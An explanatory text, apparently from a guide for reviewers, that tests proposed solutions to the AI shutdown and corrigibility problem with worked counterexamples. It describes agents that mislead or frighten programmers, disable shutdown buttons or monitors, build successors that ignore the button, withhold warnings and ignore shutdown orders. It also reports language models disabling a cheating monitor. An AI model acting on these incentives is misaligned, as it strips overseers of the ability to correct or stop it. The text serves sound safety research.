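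"Independent" is also a vague word. Reviewers are independent in *interest* if they do not gain from the mechanism's success. Conflict-of-interest rules cover this kind of independence, which removes the temptation to stop checking early. Attackers have interests too, since a break makes a good paper. That matters less, because a claimed break is usually easy to check. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, offered the defences' authors their code or examples of the images that fooled the classifiers. There is no similar way to check a claim that no attack exists. A reviewer who gains from a break is therefore much safer than one who gains from a pass, provided that others can reproduce the result.

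Independence of *assumptions* is harder to arrange, because even disinterested reviewers can easily take the same things for granted as the author. A cryptographer with no stake in SIKE, who had learned the subject from the same papers as its designers, was no more likely than they were to think of Kani's theorem. Likewise, a colleague who shares Harms's picture of an obedient AI may approve the formula because they recognise that picture in it. It can help to use reviewers from a neighbouring field, or to ask reviewers to construct their own examples before they see the author's. A second language model may add little independence of this kind, because it may have learned from much the same material as the first.

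Reviewers have independence of *information* if their evidence does not all come through the author. They need the formula, the code and, for a white-box claim, the model's weights, but they should derive the consequences and run the attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues found the missing operation in the detection defence by reading the code, because the paper did not define the attack precisely enough to show it. For the 2018 study, the attackers wrote their own implementations of the defences. A reviewer who has only the paper, as conference referees often do, sees only the experiments that the author chose to report. A new conversation with a chatbot supplies some of this independence because it contains none of the earlier encouragement, but the chatbot still relies on the author's summary.

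An author's list of suspected weaknesses can undermine any reviewer's independence if the reviewer reads it too early. In a long exchange under Harms's essay, one reader focused on the measure of value change, which Harms had already said was inadequate, while the error was in the definition of power. Reviewers can avoid this by working out what an agent would do with the formula, or how they would attack the filter, and writing that down before they read the author's list.

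## Finding counterexamples to a formal objective

A formal objective determines what a perfect optimiser will do, so a reviewer can look for flaws in it with pencil and paper. The reviewer tries to construct a small situation that meets the proposal's assumptions but in which the highest-scoring behaviour violates the property the proposal claims to guarantee. The counterexamples that refuted early solutions to the shutdown problem need only two or three actions and perhaps a coin toss. A search in the following order would have found them, along with the flaw in Harms's formula for power.

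1. Assume a perfect optimiser. The agent knows all its options, calculates correctly and gives no weight to what the formula's author meant.
2. Find the policy that really scores highest. Calculate the scores of several policies, including some that nobody would want, instead of checking that the intended policy scores well.
3. Inspect every negative term and every conditional expectation. A minus sign in front of a measure of value rewards the agent for making that value low. A conditional expectation is an average over only the cases in which some event happens, so the agent may be able to raise it by changing which cases those are.
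4. Try extreme and degenerate policies. Make the stakes enormous and the costs tiny, push probabilities towards 0 and 1, and include policies such as doing nothing or pressing the button at once.
5. Let the agent build successors. Give it an action that creates another agent or rewrites its own code, and check whether the promise still holds for the result.
6. Test each repair afresh. A repaired formula is a new formula, so rerun the old counterexamples and then start again from the first step.

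The first step assumes perfect optimisation, which no real system achieves. Soares and colleagues defend this kind of caution with the example of an agent that would gain by deceiving its programmers. If the programmers subtract points for deception, the agent still gains from changing their beliefs, so it does best to search for a way of doing so that their definition of deception doesn't cover. Programmers who rely on that search failing have built a system that looks for ways to harm them. It is better to remove the agent's incentive to search, and a reviewer has to assume that the search would succeed in order to check whether that incentive is gone.

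### A fixed reward for shutting down

In the three-step model of the shutdown button, the simplest objective uses the normal utility function $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The agent always obeys a press because ignoring it yields less reward. The problem arises at the first action, when the agent can still influence whether anyone presses the button.

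Suppose normal work is worth 10 and leads to a press half the time. The agent could instead mislead its programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to 0.1, or frighten them, which raises it to 0.9. Either takes some effort, which reduces the value of the work to 9.

| First action | Value if no press | Chance of a press | Score, reward 0 | Score, reward 10 | Score, reward 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
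| Work normally | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Mislead | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Frighten | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

With a shutdown reward of 0, misleading the programmers scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and beats normal work, which scores 5. With a reward of 20, frightening them scores 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 and beats normal work, which scores 15. Soares and colleagues prove that any action that gives up some normal value to make a button press less likely is worthwhile if the reward is below some threshold, and any action that gives up some normal value to make a press more likely is worthwhile if the reward is above some threshold. In this example, the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25.

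The fourth step of the procedure removes most of the gap between those two numbers, where a reward seems to solve the problem. If the agent loses 0.1 instead of 1 by manipulating, the thresholds move to 9.775 and 10.025. As this loss approaches zero, both thresholds approach 10, which is the most the agent can get when nobody presses. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest a reward of 10 in this simple case.

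The right value then changes whenever the agent's prospects do. If a setback reduces the value of normal work to 6, a reward of 10 gives the agent a reason to frighten the programmers, because doing so is worth 9.5 and not doing so is worth 8. If good luck raises the value of normal work to 30, misleading them is worth 27.1 and not misleading them is worth 20. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game. A blue box holds 100 dollars if a covered coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails. A red box holds 50 dollars, and the player gets it only if somebody presses a button. The player doesn't care about the button until the attendant uncovers the coin, but then wants it pressed if the coin shows tails and wants to prevent a press if it shows heads.

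The difficulty extends beyond this formula. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Trained agents can go wrong in the same way. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a small grid in which an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, while a button elsewhere disables such requests. An agent forbidden to refuse requests does best by detouring to the button, and one rewarded for accepting them does best by going back to trigger one on purpose. In an experiment on a version with two kinds of shutdown tile, agents almost never behaved as intended, whether they were trained with a standard method, with extra rewards for updates, or with a hard-coded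 rule to accept updates.

### Making the agent indifferent

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would only need to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation instead, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

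Soares and colleagues adapt this to the shutdown button by replacing the fixed reward with one that depends on the agent's first action, $a$. If nobody presses, the agent gets $U_N$ as before. If somebody does, it gets $U_S + f(a)$, where $U_S$ is the utility function that rewards shutting down and $f(a)$ is a correction. The correction has to make the two cases equally attractive after every first action:

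$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] = \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a] + f(a).$$

Rearranging gives

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it also has no reason to cause a press. After a press, the agent maximises $U_S$ and shuts down, because its first action is in the past, which makes $f$ a constant, and adding a constant to every option doesn't change which is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though $f$ depends on what the agent will do after a press, and that depends on a utility function containing $f$.

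The agent's expected utility is now the same whether or not anyone presses, so the probability of a press drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a].$$

In the table above, normal work now scores 10 and both kinds of manipulation score 9, whatever the chance of a press. The agent obeys the button and will not give up any normal value, however small, to change the chance of a press in either direction. It therefore meets the inequality that the claim sheet substituted for "the system will not resist shutdown".

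Until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent also behaves exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser that is certain nobody will. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) calls this "effective disbelief" and treats it as something a designer might want. A reviewer should treat it as a warning, because an agent that acts on a false belief will usually accept some bets it shouldn't.

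### A coin and a mechanical arm

The new score is a conditional expectation, so the third step of the procedure applies. The agent may still gain by changing when a press happens, even though it has no reason to sacrifice anything to change how often one happens.

Soares and colleagues give an example with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, or it can build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it only watches, the average value over cases without a press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the correction gives the agent 10 in those cases too.

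This breaks the requirement that the agent have no incentive to cause a press. The requirement that it have no incentive to prevent a press fails in the same way. If somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent gains by removing it.

The proof correctly shows that the agent will not give up value to change the chance of a press. But it compares actions by their value when nobody presses, and building the arm raises that value from 5 to 10. A reviewer who tried only manipulations that reduce that value would have missed this one.

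The behaviour gets worse when the agent can gamble for larger payoffs. Suppose it can give up work worth 10 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000. If it also arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses, the button stays unpressed only when the ticket wins, so the plan scores 1,000 and the agent chooses it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't reach its shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets a disappointing result, so that its programmers press the button. If its programmers tend to shut it down when things go very well by its own standards, it has an incentive to change the programmers.

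*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no form of indifference can avoid such bets while meeting two attractive conditions. The first is that when two actions lead to the same chance of the button being pressed, the agent should choose the one with the higher expected value. The second is that when one action is better than another whether or not the button is pressed, the agent should choose it, regardless of how it affects the chance of a press. The original example involves a courier travelling between two countries at war. A commenter suggested a shutdown button version, in which the agent can look alarming or safe and also bet on whether anyone will press the button.

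| Action | Value if no press | Value if press | Chance of no press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look alarming, bet on no press | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Look alarming, bet on a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Look safe, bet on a press | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Look safe, bet on no press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The condition on equal chances implies that an alarming agent should bet on a press and a safe-looking agent should bet against one. The condition on indifference implies that an agent betting on a press should look safe, since 0.0 is better than −0.1 and 1.0 is better than 0.9, and that an agent betting against a press should look alarming. These four preferences form a circle, so no agent with consistent preferences can have them all.

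Any proposed objective must get at least one of the table's four comparisons wrong, so a reviewer can quickly test an objective by working out which. Under utility indifference, the agent's choice depends only on the no-press column, so it behaves alarmingly and bets that nobody will react. That choice has an expected value of 0.1, when 0.8 was available.

The shutdown problem may still be solvable despite this result, since a good solution might violate one of the conditions without causing harm. The same commenter thought that the condition on equal chances should be dropped. Suppose an AI can improve human intelligence either through careful studies or by releasing a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance that anyone presses the shutdown button is close to zero either way, and the virus works sooner, so the condition favours the virus.

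### Successors that ignore the button

For the fifth step, Soares and colleagues imagine that the agent is starting a construction project and has to write software for the heavy machinery. It can spend a little extra time making the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button, or it can leave that feature out. Suppose the extra work lowers the project's value from 10 to 9.99, and machines that keep running after a press would be a disaster, worth −1,000,000 under $U_S$.

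| Software | $U_N$ if no press | $U_S$ if press | Correction $f$ | Total if press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves the feature out. The disaster lowers $U_S$ by a million, but the correction subtracts the expected value of $U_S$, so the correction rises by a million. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however large the disaster. The agent will give up nothing to keep its successors, or its own rewritten code, obedient to the button. It has no preference if both kinds of software cost the same, so the result doesn't mean that it will always build disobedient machines, but safety features nearly always cost something.

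The cause is a minus sign in front of a measure of value, as it was in Harms's formula. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." It also considers agents that make a series of choices. If the designers calculate the correction once and never update it, the agent will disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different one. If the correction updates as the agent acts, it compensates the agent for every harm the agent does to its future ability to shut down.

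The same cancellation removes any preference for shutting down well. In an example from *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an AI that controls a fleet of drones should land them before it switches itself off. The designers can give a careful landing a high value under $U_S$ and a crash a low one, but the correction brings both to the same total. The AI will therefore not prepare for a careful landing if preparing means giving up any utility beforehand.

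A button that doesn't work is another case worth trying. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* points out that an indifferent AI may not care whether humans change its utility function or try to change it and fail. A failed attempt is an odd situation, with people panicking and trying again, and a designer who assumes the button works is unlikely to consider it.

Soares and colleagues thought the successor problem would be harder to fix than the coin problem, because compensation is central to the technique. They say that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the successor problem, but that its agent still acts on false beliefs and accepts bad gambles.

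### The counterfactual repair

Soares and colleagues also suggested a way to deal with the mechanical arm. Their formula uses a conditional expectation, which averages over the cases in which nobody presses the button. The alternative is to use a counterfactual, which is what would happen if something from outside held the button up and left everything else unchanged. Building an arm changes which cases have no press, but it doesn't change how a coin lands in a world where the button is held up.

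Arbital describes several attempts to reach this idea, which show why every repair needs its own test. One gave the two utility functions fixed weights, such as 0.75 for $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and 0.25 for $U_S$ if somebody does, so that the agent would gain nothing by changing the real chances. But both terms were still expectations conditional on whether the button was pressed. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, the agent does well to arrange for the button to be pressed if and only if the asteroid hits, because the cases without a press then contain no impact. The next attempt set the weights equal to the real chances of a press and no press under the agent's chosen plan. In the asteroid case, no plan is stable, because adopting the best plan changes the weights and makes a different plan best.

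The version that survives both tests replaces conditioning with intervention. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call it causal indifference and trace it to a proposal by Jessica Taylor in 2016. In the notation used here, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no press})] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{press})],$$

where "do" means that an outside intervention sets the button, whatever would otherwise have caused or prevented a press. With the button held up, the coin is worth 5 whether or not the agent builds an arm, so the arm isn't worth even a small cost. There is no minus sign either, which takes care of the construction machinery. Obedient machines score 9.99 + 0 and disobedient ones score 10 − 1,000,000. The repair therefore deals with both of the failures that Soares and colleagues found, including the one they expected to be harder.

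Repeating the procedure reveals a different failure. Suppose the agent discovers that its project will poison a river. Warning the programmers would lower its score by 0.01 and would certainly lead them to press the button. The score treats the button as set from outside, so the agent gets no credit for the press that the warning would cause, and it scores 0.01 higher by keeping quiet. Carey and Everitt identify this gap in causal indifference, which gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed. They prove that causal indifference produces a policy that is safe to shut down, provided that an agent with no reason to influence the human will also leave the human alert enough to ask for a shutdown when one is needed. That condition fails in the river example. Arbital records a more tentative worry that an agent reasoning this way might give little or no probability to the world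 it is actually in, because it has to ignore real connections between the button and everything else.

Some people still conclude that the problem is easy. One forum commenter read that mathematicians at several workshops had failed to find a good answer, and within seconds had an idea that seemed to work. After a few more minutes, the commenter still couldn't find a fault in it. A reader then pointed to Armstrong's papers, and the commenter recognised the idea as utility indifference with a known change that stops the agent from "managing the news", as the arm does. The commenter maintains that the idea fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals without giving it a reason to control the switch.

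In the commenter's example, Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge, where he will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When somebody presses it, a device calculates each journey time from Bob's current position and adjusts his pay to cancel the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. The device calculates this payment at the moment of the press, so the payment already reflects any bad news. If Bob's route to the bridge has just closed, for example, a press will not restore the money he has lost, so he has no reason to arrange one.

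The commenter seems to be right about the narrow problem, provided that the device knows as much as Bob does. If Bob has heard about a closed road and the device hasn't, it will overpay him for a press and he will want one. The commenter also acknowledges that Bob will not spend even one second preparing for a change of destination, which is a serious limitation. Suppose Bob can save a minute on the way to the bridge by wrecking a crossing, which makes the cathedral 210 minutes away. The payment for a press rises from £10 to £191, so he gains £1 whether or not Alice presses, and he wrecks the crossing. The construction machinery example has the same problem. The idea meets the requirements about preventing and causing a press, but not the one about preserving the ability to shut down. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as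 an unsolved design problem. This conflicts less with the commenter's assessment than it appears to, because the two concern different lists of requirements.

In a paper revised in August 2026, Hudson proposes a newer repair. The agent can refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty. Each action is scored by what it would be worth under the original goal *if the agent refused*, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose the direct route to a target is worth 10 with refusal, and a detour to disable the shutdown button is worth 9. The agent takes the direct route, because it can already refuse a shutdown without disabling the button, and it accepts any request because of the bonus. The agent is also myopic, meaning that it maximises only the score of its present choice, so it has no reason to keep its goal for later. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal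 and doesn't reduce performance before the first request.

The coin and the arm don't break this version, since an agent scored as though it will refuse gains nothing from a button press. Accidental damage to the button is a problem, though. If the quickest route to the target runs over the cable that carries shutdown requests, the agent takes that route and cuts the cable, because a quicker route is worth more under the original goal. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block a shutdown as an unintended side effect, and advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel for updates always penalizes the agent. But a designer can add a penalty for cutting the cable only after noticing that the agent might cut it.

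### Repairs that change the claim

Successors are a problem for Hudson's basic method too, because software that ignores the button may still be worth slightly more under the original goal. An extension penalises every action that creates an agent without the right kind of goal, and Hudson proves that it works when all such actions are known in advance. The original requirement was that the agent build only obedient successors, but the extended method guarantees only that the agent will avoid the actions listed in advance. An unlisted action that creates a disobedient successor is therefore a counterexample to the original requirement but not to the new one.

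A proposer can also change the claim by redefining usefulness. Thorstad examines a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to delay a shutdown. The agents collect coins on a grid, and the method scores their usefulness by comparing the coins they collect with the maximum possible in a run of the same length. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 1,000. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability and then plays perfectly gets the maximum score, but it collects 500.5 coins on average when it could have collected 1,000. Thorstad points out that this loss can be arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, but a reader who sees only the score could easily miss the difference.

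Thorstad's own paper makes a more thorough revision, to the shutdown problem itself. The task is to design agents that shut down when requested, and don't try to prevent such requests, in circumstances where their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Otherwise they should pursue their goals competently. The request doesn't have to come through a button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown and also sets aside deception, the repair of safety measures and the obedience of successors. The problem is this narrow because Thorstad wants to examine the argument that people could not switch off an AI that was about to destroy them, and an agent that resists shutdown during a harmless task is little evidence for that.

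Under the revised list, several counterexamples that were fatal in 2015 stop counting.

| Counterexample | 2015 requirements | Thorstad's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Reward too low, agent misleads its programmers | Breaks the ban on preventing a press | Breaks the ban on preventing requests, but only where a catastrophe would follow |
| Reward too high, agent frightens its programmers | Breaks the ban on causing a press | Allowed, unless it makes the agent incompetent |
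| Arm that presses the button on tails | Breaks the ban on causing a press | Allowed, unless it makes the agent incompetent |
| Machinery that ignores the button | Breaks the requirement on successors | Set aside |

Replacing the button with a request also introduces a new argument, because a request gives the agent information, while a press only stops it. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat what it has found in the street but drops it when asked. An agent that cares about what people want may take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, in which case it will prefer to stop.

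This works only if the agent's goal gives the request that kind of weight. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction, is unsure what produces it, and learns that drugs do. If its programmers object, it has no reason to stop drugging people, because the drugs achieve its goal. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects future systems to care so little about human wishes should state that assumption and defend it. That is reasonable in a debate about how dangerous AI is likely to be, but a reviewer with a particular formula doesn't need to settle that debate, because they can work out from the formula whether a request would change what the agent does.

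The proposer may change the requirements, but this creates a different claim that needs a new claim sheet. The reviewer should rerun every earlier counterexample against the new claim and report which still break it, which it now allows, and which it no longer covers.

The last group needs care, because the way a term is defined can make a case a counterexample again. Carey and Everitt consider a system shut down only when any agents it has created have shut down too. If Thorstad's requirements use the term in that sense, an agent that switches itself off while its machines carry on towards a catastrophe has not obeyed the request.

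## Checking what a safety proof assumes

A theorem that an agent always shuts down can be true and still offer no protection if its definition of shutting down leaves out machines the agent has built. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the definitions capture the property people care about, and whether the assumptions can hold in a real system.

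### What a proof assistant settles

A proof assistant such as Lean checks only whether a theorem's conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. This is useful because expert readers miss errors. OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating messages, was published with a security proof in 2004 and became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge OCB2 messages, and other cryptographers soon found a way to decrypt messages encrypted with it. The proof relied on a theorem about one of OCB2's components, but OCB2 did not always meet the theorem's restrictions on how that component is used. Lean would not have accepted the proof without a demonstration that OCB2 met those restrictions.

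Lean accepts whatever definitions the author writes. It also accepts a theorem whose assumptions cannot all be true, since anything follows from a contradiction. A reviewer should therefore ask for one worked example, however small, that satisfies every assumption.

A good way to test a definition is to look for a system that meets it but is plainly unacceptable. Carey and Everitt test a property they call shutdown alignment this way. A system has this property if it shuts down whenever carrying on would be worse for the human. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its users into asking for the wrong thing, works out what they really want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down when it should, so it meets the definition. But a user who just wants the chatbot to do as it is told would be better off with it switched off.

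Carey and Everitt's stricter property has three parts. The agent must obey every request to shut down, it must ensure that the human makes the request whenever stopping would be better, and stopping must do no harm on average. Without the last part, an agent could make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to switch it off. Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that provably satisfies all three parts, but it needs the human's true utility function as an input, which nobody can supply. As they point out, anyone who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it.

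Other assumptions, such as exact arithmetic, are easier to overlook. Some programs try to prove that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer, and many of them treat the classifier's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0 instead of 1. In a 2021 paper, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding to alter a classifier's answers on images for which a verifier had certified it as robust, using changes within the certified limits. This was possible because the proof covered an idealised version of the network that differed from the one running on the computer.

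### Why an uncertain robot defers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering a single action. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Being switched off is worth 0.

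| Robot's choice | Expected value with a rational human |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

A rational human stops the action only when it would do harm, so a robot that waits for the human's decision keeps the gains and avoids the losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be good or bad. This gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working, whereas utility indifference at best removes an agent's reason to disable it.

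The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability $e$, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which beats acting at once only if $e$ is below 40%. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so it waits only if she errs less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that favours the action defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the general case similarly, with deference depending on the agent's confidence in its own decision and in the human's.

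A robot that is certain has no reason to wait for a human who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for their game, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using a different model of human error. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that doubts more than its evidence warrants is less useful.

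An AI system is sometimes right to ignore a human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command from someone likely to choose badly is a feature or a bug. A reviewer can settle this from the claim sheet. If the claim is that the system shuts down on request, a refusal is a counterexample even when it is wise.

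Human rationality may not be enough either if the machine has information the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the two players different information. Suppose an assistant plans to delete a folder. It can see whether a backup exists, its user can see whether anyone still needs the folder, and neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely.

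| | Nobody needs the folder | Somebody needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 10 | 1 |
| No backup | 5 | −10 |

If the assistant always asks, a user who knows that somebody needs the folder expects deletion to be worth −4.5 and refuses. Refusing gives up the 1 in the top row, and the average result is 3.75. If the assistant asks only when there is no backup, the average is 4, so it does better by sometimes bypassing a rational user whose goals it shares. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

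### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the assumption, made so far, that the robot is right about which outcomes are possible. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a robot learns a human's goals while helping to achieve them. In the paper's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot's formula gives 54 instead of −50.

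The faulty robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and either value is higher than that of the safe action or of being off. An order to shut down can change how likely the robot thinks each value is, but it can't make shutting down look better than the risky action, so the robot ignores the order. A loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers the average result by 2.5. Since nothing in the game is actually worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

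The truth is not among the possibilities that the robot considers, even though the robot is still uncertain and the human still knows what she wants. The theorems about deference assume that the robot has correct beliefs given the evidence, which requires it to start with a correct model. Carey observes that a shutdown button is for cases in which all other assurances have failed, so this assumption is likely to fail in the cases where people need the button. A reviewer should look for this pattern in any safety proof, because an assumption that fails one time in ten is tolerable if the failures are unrelated to the danger, but not if they cause it.

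Carey compares this robot with one that has a hard-wired rule to obey shutdown orders. The human can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown, which yields 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. This design requires one small module to be correct instead of the robot's entire model of human values. It fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works, because the faulty robot will do so.

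Carey and Everitt later listed conditions under which agents of this kind shut down when they should. The agent must be able to work out the human's values from its observations, control whether it shuts down, and know everything the human has observed. The human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. A proposer who relies on the Off-Switch Game should say which of these conditions hold in the planned system and how others could verify that.

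### An agent rewarded for waiting

Deference would be more reliable if it didn't depend on the agent's opinion of the human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) achieves this by rewarding deference directly. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, which cover waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. The weights are meant to ensure that doing the task better never makes up for breaking a safety rule.

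The first term gives the agent +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off, so the theorem that the agent always waits in a single round follows almost immediately. The result is still a real advance on the Off-Switch Game, because it holds even if the human is error-prone or poorly informed. But if the human then orders a shutdown, the shutdown is automatic under the rules of the game, so the proof doesn't show that an agent able to ignore the order would obey it.

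The definition of a working switch has a more serious problem. Nayebi defines the shut-down states as all those that follow when the agent switches itself off, or when it waits and the human orders it off. The switch counts as working if waiting and then receiving the order leads to a shut-down state, which is always true under the first definition. If somebody has cut the wire and the machine keeps running after the order, it still counts as being in a shut-down state. The second term is therefore always zero and does not penalize the agent for cutting the wire. Defining the shut-down states independently, for example as those in which the agent's processors have stopped, would fix this. Lean would not have caught the problem, because the theorem is still true.

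Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, with agents that can create other agents, and there the assumptions become very restrictive. The agent values a reward one step ahead at a fraction $\gamma$ of an immediate one, a reward two steps ahead at $\gamma^2$, and so on. The theorem requires three safety margins, each calculated from the weights, to exceed $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $M$ is the maximum size of the total score in one round. One of these margins is smaller than $\alpha_4$, the weight on avoiding side effects. $M$ is larger than $4\alpha_4$, because it includes $\alpha_4$ and three larger weights. Therefore

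$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2M\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}.$$

Whatever the weights, the agent has to value the next step at less than a ninth of the present one, and the step after that at less than an eighty-first. Researchers who train agents for long tasks commonly set the discount factor $\gamma$ at around 0.99. An agent that meets the theorem's condition hardly plans at all, and planning is what gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown.

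The theorem also allows for errors in learning the five terms, but the bound on the probability of failure grows quickly with the number of rounds. With $\gamma$ below a ninth, the bound multiplies the error by more than 400 million over ten rounds. The theorem also assumes a limit on the error in every possible history, whereas Nayebi's abstract describes terms learned to a small mean-squared error, which is an average. If a learned score is wrong by 1 in one history out of a million and right in all the others, its mean-squared error is one in a million, but its maximum error is 1, and an optimiser may well search for that one history.

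The theorem also guarantees that people benefit overall, under further assumptions. It assumes a vigilant human, who orders a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse. Because the agent asks before every action, someone has to judge every action properly. The theorem also requires the usefulness of safe behaviour to be at least $B$ even in the worst case. But $B$ is the most that any round can be worth, so every safe history would have to achieve the maximum. Even then, the formula for the permitted error gives zero. Asking for a worked example that satisfies every assumption would have exposed this quickly.

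### Two ways of ignoring shutdown

Hudson's method scores each action as though the agent will refuse any update, and its assumptions are easier to satisfy. Its corrigibility guarantee requires that preventing updates is not itself part of the original goal. Its performance guarantee also requires that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is.

Hudson expects that any failure of this second condition will probably help, because people may cooperate more with an agent they can correct. But it could also hurt, because a competitor who knows that the agent accepts every request sent through the approved channel has a good reason to break into that channel. This would undermine the claim about performance but not the claim about corrigibility, so a reviewer should note which part of a theorem depends on each assumption.

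In the post *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson discusses what it would take to build an agent with these goals. The agent's scores are predictions of what would happen if it refused an update, so training must sometimes let it refuse, or the predictions will have no connection with reality. The theory also assumes that the agent chooses actions for what they cause, not for what they indicate about the world or similar agents. Hudson considers this one of the biggest theoretical limitations. He expresses high confidence in the results within the model and moderate confidence that the model captures what matters. Authors rarely separate these two judgments so clearly, and a reviewer could usefully ask every proposer to do so.

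Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When told to pursue the transformed version of the goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, though they cheated about as often as before. This is encouraging evidence about prompting models with that instruction, but it doesn't show that any of them actually maximises the transformed goal, as the theorem assumes.

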